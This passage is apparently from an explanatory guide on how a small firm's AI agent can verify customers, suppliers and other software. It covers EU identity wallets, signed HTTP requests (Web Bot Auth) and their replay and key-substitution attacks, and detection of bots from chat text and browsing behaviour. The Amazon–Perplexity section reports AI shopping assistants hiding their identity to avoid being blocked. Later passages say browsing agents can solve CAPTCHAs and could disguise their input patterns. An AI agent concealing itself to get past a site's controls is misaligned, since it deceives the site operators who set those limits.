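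So far this is a proposal. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity gave no timetable, and Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that they haven't named the coalition's members. The main argument of Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) is about agents that run on an operator's servers, so it largely doesn't cover a program on a customer's own laptop. Both companies also have products to sell here, and Tools for Humanity makes one of the identifiers that would qualify for the top level. Users may also be reluctant. Only 15% of the 4,050 European consumers surveyed by the identity company Signicat said they would trust AI to use their digital identity, according to Biometric Update.

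### How many people hold one

The largest official scheme is the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a free phone app for storing official credentials. Under EU law, each member state had to offer at least one by 24 December 2026. Mondaq's *The European Digital Identity Wallet Now Has A Timetable* explains that the date falls 24 months after the first detailed rules took effect. Banks, energy and telecoms companies, healthcare providers and large online platforms must accept the wallet a year later. The wallet supports selective disclosure, and its dashboard lists who has received the user's data.

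Most EU countries will be late in launching their digital identity wallets. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that three countries had delivered theirs. In October, El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported only that the three, Italy, Greece and Denmark, said they could try to launch on time. Six others had a trial version, 17 were still working on theirs, and Bulgaria admitted it would miss the deadline. By 2 December, a senior Latvian official was saying that practically no country would launch on time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

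Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a launch. Biometric Update's *Romania sets January 14 launch for national EUDI Wallet* reports that Romania plans a limited trial on 22 December to meet the deadline, a public launch on 14 January 2027 and full certification only in December 2027. The lack of certification is also a problem for verifiers. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties*, published in the weeks before the deadline, found no national wallet listed as certified on the European Commission's register, and a Signicat executive thought the formal requirements might take until late 2027.

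Even then, the joinery firm won't benefit directly, because a company that isn't registered in a member state can't sign up to check the wallets. A customer from Dublin could not use her wallet to prove her identity to a British joiner.

World ID is not limited to one country or region, but it is also rare. Tools for Humanity, the company behind it, reports more than 40 million users, about 0.5% of the world's population, and says it has verified nearly 20 million of them in person.

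### What the issuer checked

A credential is only as reliable as the issuer's check of the person, because a false claim can carry a valid signature. For official identities, this check is called identity proofing, and it usually involves comparing the applicant with an identity document.

NIST's current identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4 (2025), limit the error rates for parts of this process. Software that compares an applicant's face with the photograph on a document may match at most one impostor in 10,000 and reject at most one genuine applicant in 100. Automated document checks may accept up to 10% of false documents and reject up to 10% of real ones.

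The face check looks a thousand times stricter, but a forger can bypass it by putting his own photograph on a false document. His face then matches, and only the document check stands in his way. If he applies to five issuers, each at the permitted limit, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one accepts the document is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

These are upper limits, so a good system should do better. NIST also has issuers check the applicant's details against other records, which should catch some forgers. At the same limits, though, nearly 11% of genuine applicants (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) would fail at least one of the two checks on the first attempt, and an agent that insisted on a credential would then turn them away because of the issuer's mistake.

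The one-in-10,000 figure applies to impostors who show their own faces, not to those who use software to imitate the victim's. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, cloned voices often got past an equally strict verifier. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity claims that fraudsters sometimes need no more than 12 months to defeat a new check that a live person is present. His company sells an alternative that relies on scanning people in person, so he has an interest in saying this, but the voice results lend his claim some support.

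Reading the chip in an identity card avoids the problem of forged documents, because the state signs the data on the chip. Romania will enrol people remotely this way, using the card and its PIN, and will enrol holders of older cards in person. Someone who has a relative's card and knows the PIN could presumably still enrol as the relative.

Employers' credentials have no comparable limits. The reliability of a Marsh & Cole credential saying that someone works there depends on the company's payroll records and on who in the office can issue credentials.

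### Lending, selling and doing without

Answering the challenge proves control of a key, but the check can't distinguish the key's owner from someone the owner is helping. A wallet may require a fingerprint before it signs, but a willing owner will supply one. An impostor therefore only has to pay for a willing owner's help. If an owner rents out a credential for £50, the credential is weak grounds for paying a £4,800 invoice, but the fee would still deter someone who had to rent a separate credential for each of five hundred free site visits.

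People are more reluctant to lend a credential with their name on it, because fraud committed with it will lead back to them. Personhood credentials remove this deterrent because they are designed to hide the holder's identity. The remaining deterrent is that each person gets only one credential and can't replace it if a service bans their pseudonym, which matters only to people who value the service.

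An agent can currently learn very little from a missing credential. As an invented example, suppose 3% of genuine callers from accountancy practices can show a staff credential and 0.1% of impostors can. Showing one multiplies the odds that a caller is genuine by 30. Not showing one hardly changes the odds, because 97% of genuine callers and 99.9% of impostors can't show one. If 95% of genuine callers held one, impostors would be about 20 times as likely as genuine callers to lack one, and the agent would have good reason to stop and check. That change would come from more people holding credentials, with no improvement in the cryptography.

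Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) notes that using the wallet is voluntary under EU law and that people who decline must not be put at a disadvantage, so some people will not have a credential. An agent can accept a credential as a quick check, but it needs another way to verify everyone else, such as calling an accountant on the number it already has.

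## Signed requests from other software agents

When the hotel group's software asks the joinery firm's web endpoint for the price of forty doors, the runtime has two traditional clues to who sent the request. One is the User-Agent header, a line of text that names the sending program, though the sender can put any name there. The other is the internet address the request came from, which may reveal only the hotel group's cloud provider if the group rents its servers.

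Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard under which programs sign their requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) defines it for a working group of the IETF, the body that also standardises DMARC. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The document is a September 2026 draft that expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it, so details may change.

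### From the key to the check

The operator of the hotel group's software first creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a key directory, a small file at a fixed path on its own website. For each request, the program signs selected parts with the private key and adds three headers. The price request might look like this, with the long codes cut short:

```
GET /prices?item=oak-door&quantity=40 HTTP/1.1
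Host: joinery.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://hotelgroup.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1791363600;
                 expires=1791363900;
                 keyid="NFcWBst6...";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:gHzpLNeH...:
```

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | Gives the website that publishes the program's public keys |
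| `"@authority"` | Adds the receiving host, `joinery.example`, to the signed text |
| `"signature-agent";key="sig1"` | Adds the hotel group's web address to the signed text, so that nobody can swap it for another |
| `created` and `expires` | Limit the signature to a period, here five minutes, in seconds counted from 1970 |
| `keyid` | Identifies the public key by its fingerprint, a short code computed from the key |
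| `tag` | Marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature, since other schemes use the same signing format |
| `Signature` | Holds the signature itself |

The runtime reads the web address in Signature-Agent, fetches the key directory from that website over an encrypted connection and picks out the key whose fingerprint matches. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. A signature made for a request to another firm would fail this check because the host would differ. The runtime also checks that the signature hasn't expired. It can keep the directory for as long as the website allows, which is a day in Meunier and Major's sample, so it doesn't have to fetch it again for each request.

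Fetching the directory is itself risky because a stranger chose the address. The address could point to a machine inside the firm's network or to a server that sends an endless file. Meunier and Major tell receivers to refuse private network addresses and to limit the file's size and how long they wait for it. The runtime should fetch the directory, because a model that opened the address with its browsing tool would read whatever the stranger had put there.

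### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature proves, in Meunier and Major's words, that "a holder of a key that URL publishes signed the covered message." They add that it doesn't show who operates the program, whether the program is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can therefore sign every request correctly from his own domain, as he can with email.

Before attributing the price request to the hotel group, the runtime also has to establish that `hotelgroup.example` belongs to the group. It can do this the same way as for a supplier's email domain, and lookalike domains are just as much of a problem here.

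Even if the firm has never heard of the domain, it can tell from the signature whether the same party has come back. Meunier and Major make this the first aim of the protocol. The runtime can save the directory's address on the first request and recognise the operator a month later, even if the key has changed, because the operator can publish a new key at the same address. But a misbehaving operator can abandon that address and start again at another, since a new domain costs only a few pounds. Blocking an address therefore works poorly against a determined nuisance, and the protocol is much better at letting an honest program build up a good record.

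A program can also direct the receiver to a key file at some other path on a website, but this is weaker evidence of who is asking. The encrypted connection confirms which host served the file, but on a site where users publish their own pages, any of them might have put it there. Only the fixed path is reserved for whoever runs the domain, so a runtime that needs to match a request with a company should accept keys only from that path.

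If a thief steals the private key, the hotel group can only remove the matching public key from its directory. Receivers find out when they next refresh their copies. If the joinery runtime fetched the directory at 11:59 and may keep it for a day, a key that the hotel group removes at noon will keep passing the check until 11:59 the next morning. The runtime can avoid this by fetching the directory again before it accepts anything expensive, such as an order.

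### A genuine signature on somebody else's request

The signature in the example covers the host and the hotel group's web address, which is all the draft requires. It doesn't cover the path, the quantity or whether the request is a question or an order. Suppose someone at the company that hosts the firm's endpoint can read its logs, including the headers. Within five minutes of the price request, he can copy the three headers onto an order for forty doors to be delivered to his own address. The signature is still valid because the host is still `joinery.example`. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, but a 24-hour signature would give him a full day to place the order.

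A program can prevent this by signing more of the request. For an order, the list of signed parts might be:

```
("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
```

`@method` and `@path` limit the signature to one kind of action at one address. `content-digest` covers a header containing a hash of the order, so the runtime must also hash the order it received and check that the two hashes match. The program can leave these parts out and still comply with the draft, so the runtime must read the list of signed parts before relying on a signature for more than the host. If the list lacks a part it needs, the runtime can refuse the request and reply with the parts it wants signed.

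The thief could still send an identical copy of the whole request. A repeated price request does no harm, but a repeated order could lead the firm to make eighty doors instead of forty. A nonce, a random code that the program uses once, prevents this if the runtime stores every accepted code until the matching signature expires. Meunier and Major let each receiver decide whether to require a nonce. They warn that if the runtime can't check its stored codes, a valid signature is no evidence that the request is new.

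An impostor can also exploit a runtime that mistakenly stores each key under its fingerprint alone. He first sends a request that names his own site, `doorbuyer.example`, and the runtime fetches his key and stores it. He then signs a second request with the same key but puts `https://hotelgroup.example` in Signature-Agent. The runtime finds the fingerprint in its store, verifies the signature and attributes the request to the hotel group.

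The hotel group can't detect or stop this, even by changing its keys, because the runtime never fetches its directory. The draft therefore requires receivers to look up the web address and the key as a pair. Under that rule, the runtime has no record of this key at `hotelgroup.example`, so it fetches the hotel group's directory, doesn't find the key there and refuses to attribute the request to the hotel group.

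### Agent cards and payment networks

Other schemes sign different things, and the firm's agent might meet several in a single deal. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different companies exchange tasks. Each agent that accepts tasks publishes an agent card, a file listing its name, skills, contact address and accepted login methods. The publisher can sign the card. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key's holder signed it, which is useful if the card comes from a catalogue or another agent.

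A signed card doesn't identify a caller, because the card is a public file and an impostor can copy it, signature included, and attach it to his own request. He doesn't need a private key to do this, but he would need one to make a Web Bot Auth signature. The card is more useful for contacting the agent it describes. If the joinery agent doubts an order, it can fetch the card from the hotel group's domain, contact the agent at the address on the card and ask whether the hotel group placed the order.

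Web Bot Auth may get a file of this kind too. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a "Signature Agent Card", in which the operator of a signing program gives the program's identity, purpose and expected request rate. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to A2A. A receiver could compare the card with what the program does. If the card describes a price checker and the program starts placing orders, the receiver has a reason to stop it. But the operator writes the card, so an honest-sounding purpose is no better evidence than a caller's introduction.

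Payment networks add a vetting step. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, uses the same signing format as Web Bot Auth. Visa approves agents before they take part and publishes their keys itself, so a shop that trusts Visa doesn't have to work out who owns an unfamiliar domain. Each signature also covers the page the agent is requesting, includes a nonce, and has a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also send signed details about the shopper, which help the shop match the request to a customer it knows.

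With Agent Pay, Mastercard registers an agent and gives it a substitute for the shopper's card number. The substitute is tied to that agent, so a thief who copies it can't simply use it from another program.

| Scheme | What the signature or token covers | Who stands behind it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | One request, or at least its host | Whoever controls the web address with the keys | Recognition of a returning program without any earlier arrangement |
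| Signed A2A card | A public description of an agent | Whoever signed the card | A reliable address for contacting that agent |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | One request to a shop, including its page | Visa, which approved the agent | A third party's vetting, and a distinction between browsing and paying |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | One agent's use of a card | Mastercard, which registered the agent | A payment token that is of little use to anyone else |

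The hotel group wants forty doors on account, invoiced at the end of the month, so the card schemes don't help the joinery firm here. They would help a shop that sells hinges online, but an approved agent may still misread a shopper's instructions. To show what she agreed to, the agent would need a signed grant from her, like the hotel group's grant to order up to £20,000 of joinery.

### Who signs, and what to do in the meantime

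OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests at its launch in July 2025, and Amazon Web Services added signing to its hosted browser for agents later that year. Both companies run the browsers on their own servers, where they can keep a private key safe. Some signers still send the Signature-Agent header in an older form, and a runtime that accepts only the new form will reject their requests.

Most web requests still carry no signature, according to Meunier and Major, though they give no figure. They advise receivers to keep their older checks while signing spreads, and one of them is a major author of the scheme at Google. One of those checks looks up the name registered for an internet address, then looks up that name to see whether it leads back to the same address. A fraudster can register the hotel group's name for an address he controls, but he can't make that name lead back to the address.

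Meunier and Major distinguish three results of a signature check. A request is verified if everything matches, and invalid if the signature, the key or the times are wrong. It is unverified if the receiver couldn't complete the check, for example because the key directory was offline. One directory failure can affect every request from an operator at once, so an agent that treated "unverified" as "forged" would turn away the hotel group whenever its website went down. Treating "unverified" as "verified" could let anyone fool the agent by naming a website that didn't answer.

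An invalid signature is more suspicious, but it can have innocent causes. The sender's clock may be wrong, or a server between the two companies may have rewritten the request's path. If the hotel group's requests start failing after months of passing, the agent can reasonably ask the hotel group about it before concluding that someone is forging them. Until it hears back, it can still give out the prices it would give any stranger.

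### A request without a signature

According to Meunier and Major, a missing signature tells the receiver nothing about the sender, including whether it is a human or a program. This is true of an unfamiliar sender, because very few senders of any kind sign, but a missing signature can be informative when the agent knows the sender's habits.

Suppose the hotel group's program has sent the firm 300 requests, all with valid signatures. If even 1% of its requests lacked one, there would be only about a 5% chance that all 300 had one. An impostor without the key can never send a valid signature on a new request. Among requests with the hotel group's name in the User-Agent header, those from such impostors are therefore probably at least a hundred times as likely to lack a valid signature as those from the hotel group. A missing signature is strong evidence of forgery, but the probability of forgery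 also depends on how often anyone poses as the hotel group. The runtime can only make this comparison if the contact book records that the hotel group signs its requests.

Most unsigned requests don't identify their sender. Many come from people using browsers, and some come from software working inside those browsers. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's computer and has an assistant that can shop for her. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, when she asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating. Amazon's computers communicate only with her browser, which is logged in to her account.

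Signing would be awkward for a browser like this even if its maker wanted to do it. If Perplexity put the same private key in every copy of Comet, a user could extract it and sign anything with it. If each copy had its own key, every site a user visited could identify them by it, which is why Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to one person. Perplexity could instead sign each request on its servers, but it would then learn about every request, and the browser would have to wait for each signature.

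### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity also had a reason not to identify its assistant. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and Perplexity then declined to use a User-Agent line that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In October 2025, Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and to identify its agents openly.

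Here the first condition for a reliable signal fails, because an assistant that identified itself risked losing access to the store. If an agent refuses every program that identifies itself, the only programs it meets will soon be ones that don't. The joinery firm can avoid this by giving signed requests something that unsigned ones don't get, such as an immediate trade price.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon's site, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on 4 August. The companies disagreed about who was acting when the assistant clicked on something. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser feature that fills in an address for the user. Amazon replied that Perplexity's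 servers directed the assistant, so its actions were Perplexity's.

The appeals court sided with Perplexity. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the store, because Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. They limited the ruling to the evidence before them. FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

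*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law instead of hacking law. On 1 December, the district judge threw out parts of the complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). Because the August ruling depended on how the two companies' computers communicate, a version of the assistant that worked differently could lead to a different result.

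Amazon has the same complaint about Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had already written in its launch announcement that Muse can't see users' passwords. Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, Meta declined, and on 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse. Evidently a site can sometimes recognise an assistant that doesn't identify itself, and the assistant's behaviour may provide clues.

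The court was deciding legal responsibility under one American statute, but its answer is also a sensible starting point for the joinery agent. Suppose Mrs Patel has an account on the firm's website and lets her browser's assistant reschedule her staircase delivery. The runtime detects her login and an ordinary browser, so it correctly identifies her as the customer. It can't tell that software made the request, but that doesn't matter for changing a delivery date.

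Whether a customer's assistant is doing what she asked may matter more if it requests that her order be cancelled and her deposit refunded to a different card. The assistant may have misunderstood her or followed an instruction on a web page, and her login would look the same either way. An assistant that can read her email might answer a confirmation message itself, so a phone call to the number on file is more likely to reach her.

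## Telling a human from a bot by behaviour

Much of the software that reaches the joinery firm won't sign its requests. Suppose the firm offers every household one free measuring visit, and last month somebody's program booked eleven visits to houses that don't exist. Now a visitor opens the chat window on the firm's website and asks for an appointment on Tuesday. To tell whether a person is typing, the agent can look at what the visitor writes and how they use the page, set them a test, or ask them.

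### Reading the conversation

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, tested how well judges can pick out the human by reading chats. The chats came from a Turing test, in which a person chats with a human and a program at the same time and then decides which is the human. The researchers kept 557 pairs of these chats and showed each pair to new judges, mostly language models. A judge who guessed would score 50% on average.

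Four programs played the bot: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out keywords and turns them into stock replies. In 271 of the pairs, the bot was GPT-4.5 or Llama, given the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who mostly answers in fewer than five words, uses some slang and never ends a sentence with a full stop.

| Judge | All pairs | Bot without a persona | Bot with a persona |
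|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text | 89.4% | About the same | About the same |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| The people who held the original chats | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The two language models nearly always identified the bot when it had no persona, but did little better than guessing when it had one. The people did worse than guessing, taking the bot for the human in six pairs out of ten. Some smaller models failed on the set as a whole, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 45% or 47% depending on its settings. A firm that runs its agent on a small model to save money may therefore get nothing useful from the model's impression of a visitor.

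The joinery agent has a harder task than these judges, who can compare two chats side by side and know that exactly one contains a human. The agent sees only one visitor at a time. GPTZero was 77.4% accurate when Hager and colleagues gave it single conversations. If it errs equally often in both directions, a verdict of "bot" is about 3.4 times as likely for a bot as for a person (77.4 ÷ 22.6). That is modest evidence, and how much the agent should conclude from it depends on what share of the firm's visitors are bots.

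GPTZero did better on the pairs when given only the witness's messages (89.4%) than when given both sides of the chat (86.2%). This matters more for an agent than it did in the experiment, where a human asked the questions, because half of the joinery chat is the agent's own machine-written text. The runtime should remove that half before it calls a detector.

### Word statistics and meaning

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and usually choosing a likely one. A statistical detector calculates how probable each word in a finished text was, given the words before it. If nearly all of them were probable, a model probably wrote the text, since people choose unexpected words more often. Hager and colleagues class GPTZero as a detector of this kind. The persona gives the bot a teenager's vocabulary and punctuation, but the model presumably still picks words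 that a model would rate as likely for a teenager, which would explain why GPTZero still worked.

Opus and GPT-5.5 instead judge the meaning of the replies. They consider whether the replies fit together and sound like something a person would say, so a bot whose replies do both can fool them.

The result reversed for ELIZA. Opus and GPT-5.5 recognised it every time, because its replies make little sense. GPTZero chose correctly in only 59.0% of the ELIZA pairs, because a person wrote ELIZA's stock phrases and their statistics don't resemble a language model's. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models more than it detects AI. This is a serious gap for the joinery firm, because much of the software that sends it messages, such as the supplier's invoicing program, fills in templates written by people.

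A text detector can also correctly identify a chatbot's wording but misclassify the sender as a bot, for example when Mrs Patel has a chatbot tidy up her message about the staircase.

Some statistical detectors don't work on chats. The open-source detector DetectGPT rewords a text slightly without changing its meaning, then measures how far the text's probability falls. The probability of machine-written text should fall further because the model that wrote it had already chosen probable wording. DetectGPT scored 46.3% when Hager and colleagues ran it with a small language model from 2022. They list short turns among the reasons chats are harder to classify than essays, and a message such as "Tuesday works" gives a detector almost nothing to measure.

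The scores in the table may overstate how well these judges would spot today's bots. Apart from ELIZA, the bots were models from 2024 and early 2025. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 came out later, so their training data may include text by the models they had to spot. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this kind of familiarity helps. It tested whether language models could tell which family of models had written a text. Most recognised their own family well and other families poorly. They were right 33.8% of the time about models old enough to have appeared in their training data, but only 14.9% of the time about newer ones, which is no better than guessing among the study's five families. All the models in the study are now out of date, but a judge will still meet the newest bots before it has seen much of their writing.

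The people in these chats also asked questions meant to unmask the bot. A customer who wants a staircase measured gives a judge less evidence, and a longer chat may not make up for it, since accuracy in the benchmark didn't rise steadily with the number of turns.

### How well people do

The Turing test that supplied the benchmark's chats gives the owner little reason to think she could spot a bot by reading the chat log herself. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen recruited undergraduates and online participants, who chatted for five minutes with a human and a program. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time with the persona and 36% without it. For Llama, the figures were 56% and 38%.

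Giving judges more time helped only a little. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a repeat with 205 new participants and 15-minute chats, in which judges picked GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59% of the time. It also lists what made judges think a witness was human: small typing errors, gaps in knowledge, and direct, informal replies. An operator can get all of these from a bot with a few lines of instructions, so they are very weak evidence.

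Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got a very different result. They let judges talk for as long as they liked, and 36 out of 37 correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. The judges were not unusually perceptive, since only 16 out of 37 identified the woman in a parallel game where a man and a woman both claimed to be her.

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that other experiments found programs could pass because their time limits were short. But in their own data the length of a game didn't predict whether the judge was right, and the 15-minute repeat still fooled more than half of its judges. Their instructions to the bot seem a likelier explanation for the different results. They told an older model to answer formally in up to two sentences, which is close to how people expect a chatbot to write. Their judges and human witnesses also came from one university, and a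 bot may struggle with questions about campus life. Students at UC San Diego did slightly better than the online participants, perhaps for the same reason.

Bergen thought that models could act human but might not be able to work out for themselves how to do it. A newer model apparently can. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a Turing test held in Finnish in May 2026, in which GPT-5.2 received the same description of the game as the human players and wrote its own instructions. The researchers expected Finnish to expose the model, because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language and makes up a small share of training data. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 took the bot for the human and 3 were undecided. Unlike a bot on the joinery firm's website, the model was given the approximate word count of the human's answer, so judges could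 not use length to tell the two apart.

Segersven and Henttonen also asked judges to explain their choice after every question, and the explanations show what cues misled them. They scored each type of reasoning from −1 (it always led to the wrong answer) to 1 (it always led to the right one).

| What the judge went by | Number of judgements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, above all colloquial wording | 58 | −0.35 |
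| Signs of a personal life, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known habits and weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Evidence of a body and surroundings | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judgements most often started from language, which was the worst guide. Probing for the weaknesses of language models looks best, but that result rests on 24 judgements and could still be chance (p = 0.059). The two researchers, working separately, often disagreed about which type a judgement belonged to, so the boundaries between the rows are blurred. The first row is still clear enough to act on, so the agent shouldn't assume a visitor is human because they write "gonna" or leave out a comma.

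### How a visitor uses the page

The firm's website can record data that never appears in the chat, such as the time between keystrokes and the path of the mouse. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) measured how well such data separates people from AI browsing agents, programs that operate a web browser on a user's behalf. They built a site with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. Fifty-six students carried out tasks on it using their own computers, and seven agents did so in 1,000 runs each: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern.

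| | Students | Browsing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | About 120 milliseconds between keys, with wide variation | Paste the text, fill the field in one step, or type with gaps of less than 10 milliseconds |
| Mouse | A continuous, curving path | The pointer appears on the target at the moment of the click |
| Scrolling | Mostly longer and more varied | Jumps, either straight to an item or in short bursts |

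Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. They report F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of a group's members the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that group. The classifier scored 0.82 using only details of the browser and computer, such as screen size and fonts. Atlas, Claude and Browser Use were hard to tell apart this way because they run in ordinary browsers on the user's machine. The classifier scored 0.9994 using only behaviour, and 1 using both.

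A perfect score means that the classifier mistook no student for a browsing agent. But the study recorded only 546 human sessions, so the test set held about 109 of them. Finding no errors in 109 sessions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.7% (a statistical rule of thumb: three divided by the number of cases). On a site with 1,000 human visitors a month, up to 27 people would be mistaken for agents. If the split was random, the training and test sets also included sessions by the same students, which made the test easier.

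Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates don't represent all internet users. Someone who fills in forms with a password manager, uses a keyboard because she can't hold a mouse steady, or taps on a phone will resemble a browsing agent on some of these measures. If the firm refused everyone whose pointer didn't curve, it would turn away some of its older and disabled customers.

The scores also dropped on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues left one task out of the training and tested on it, the classifier scored between 0.63 and 0.80 using only behaviour, and adding browser details brought it back up to between 0.93 and 0.97. It assigns every visitor to one of the seven agents or to the human group, so it can't recognise an eighth agent as new. It needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance with both kinds of data, which is soon enough for a booking form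 but too late for a visitor who reads one page and leaves.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues switched on the controls against AI bots in Cloudflare's free product. Six of the seven agents still completed the tasks, and Cloudflare blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. The comparison favours FP-Agent, which was trained on these seven agents, while Cloudflare's free controls are aimed largely at crawlers. Still, the result shows that a small firm can't assume its hosting service will spot browsing agents.

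These results describe agents that weren't trying to hide, and hiding looks easy. When the instructions for the forum task forbade pasting, Claude for Chrome switched to keystrokes, though it typed them less than a millisecond apart. A developer could add random pauses and a curved mouse path. The chat bots in the Turing test waited about a third of a second per character before sending each message, so they couldn't be identified by their speed. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race, in which the honest assistants will be the last to disguise themselves. The person who booked eleven false visits has more reason to use a disguise than Mrs Patel's assistant does.

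The firm can collect these measurements only on pages it controls. It gets no keystroke data from someone who emails it or from a program that calls its endpoint directly.

### Puzzles meant for humans

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to separate people from programs, for example by asking visitors to read distorted letters or pick out the photographs with traffic lights. It works as long as the puzzle is easy for people and hard for software. Wang and colleagues describe browsing agents as able to solve CAPTCHAs by reasoning about them. They don't measure how often the agents succeed, so the size of the problem is uncertain, but the puzzles are no longer reliably hard for software. Even before such agents existed, fraudsters could pay people to solve the puzzles for their programs.

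A solved CAPTCHA doesn't show whether a human or a bot is controlling the browser, because a bot may have solved it or asked its user to. Many current checks show no puzzle and instead score the visitor's behaviour in the background, so they have the same problems as checks based on typing and mouse data.

Puzzles are still as much of a burden to people as they were. Suppose a puzzle takes 15 seconds and the firm's site has 400 genuine visitors a month. Together they spend 100 minutes a month proving they are people, not counting those who give up or can't see the pictures. These figures are invented, but the calculation is worth doing for a real site because the owner never sees the customers who leave. A puzzle can still be worthwhile against simple programs that submit the same form thousands of times, but on the page where one customer books one visit, it probably does more harm than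 good.

### A person or an answering machine

The agent also makes calls. When it rings Mrs Patel to confirm Friday's fitting, she, her voicemail, or a call-screening assistant on her phone may answer.

Call centres have for years used answering-machine detection to tell people from recorded greetings. The software measures speech and silence in the first few seconds of a call. A person usually says "hello?" and waits for a reply, whereas a recorded greeting runs on for several seconds and often ends with a beep. The simplest version assumes a machine has answered if the speech before the first pause exceeds a set length. More complex versions also analyse the sound.

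The limit causes errors in both directions. The software can mistake a receptionist who says "Good morning, Oakyard Timber, Janet speaking, how can I help you?" without a pause for a recording, and a voicemail greeting that says only "Leave a message" for a person. If 5% of the people who answer talk past the limit, then in 120 calls answered by people, the agent will take six of them for machines and either hang up or read a message over them. A longer limit reduces that number, but everyone who answers then waits in silence while the software decides.

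Regulators have acted to curb the nuisance of silent calls. The US Telemarketing Sales Rule counts a sales call as abandoned if the caller doesn't connect the person to a sales representative within two seconds of the end of their greeting. Ofcom, the UK telecoms regulator, can fine companies that persistently make silent or abandoned calls. These rules grew out of call centres that dial more numbers than their staff can handle. A single call to Mrs Patel about her staircase is different, but she would still find it unsettling to answer the phone and hear nothing.

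An agent that does its own talking doesn't need to know whether a person or a machine has answered before it speaks. A call centre wants to know first because it pays staff to talk only to live people. The joinery agent can say at once that it is calling for the firm about Friday, then listen. If it hears a beep, it can start again and leave a short message without private details. This removes the silence at the start of the call and makes most mistakes harmless.

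It doesn't help with a call-screening assistant, which greets the caller, stops and waits for a reply just as a person does. In that case, and with the visitor in the chat window, the agent can ask whether it is dealing with a person or a bot.

### Asking whether it is an AI

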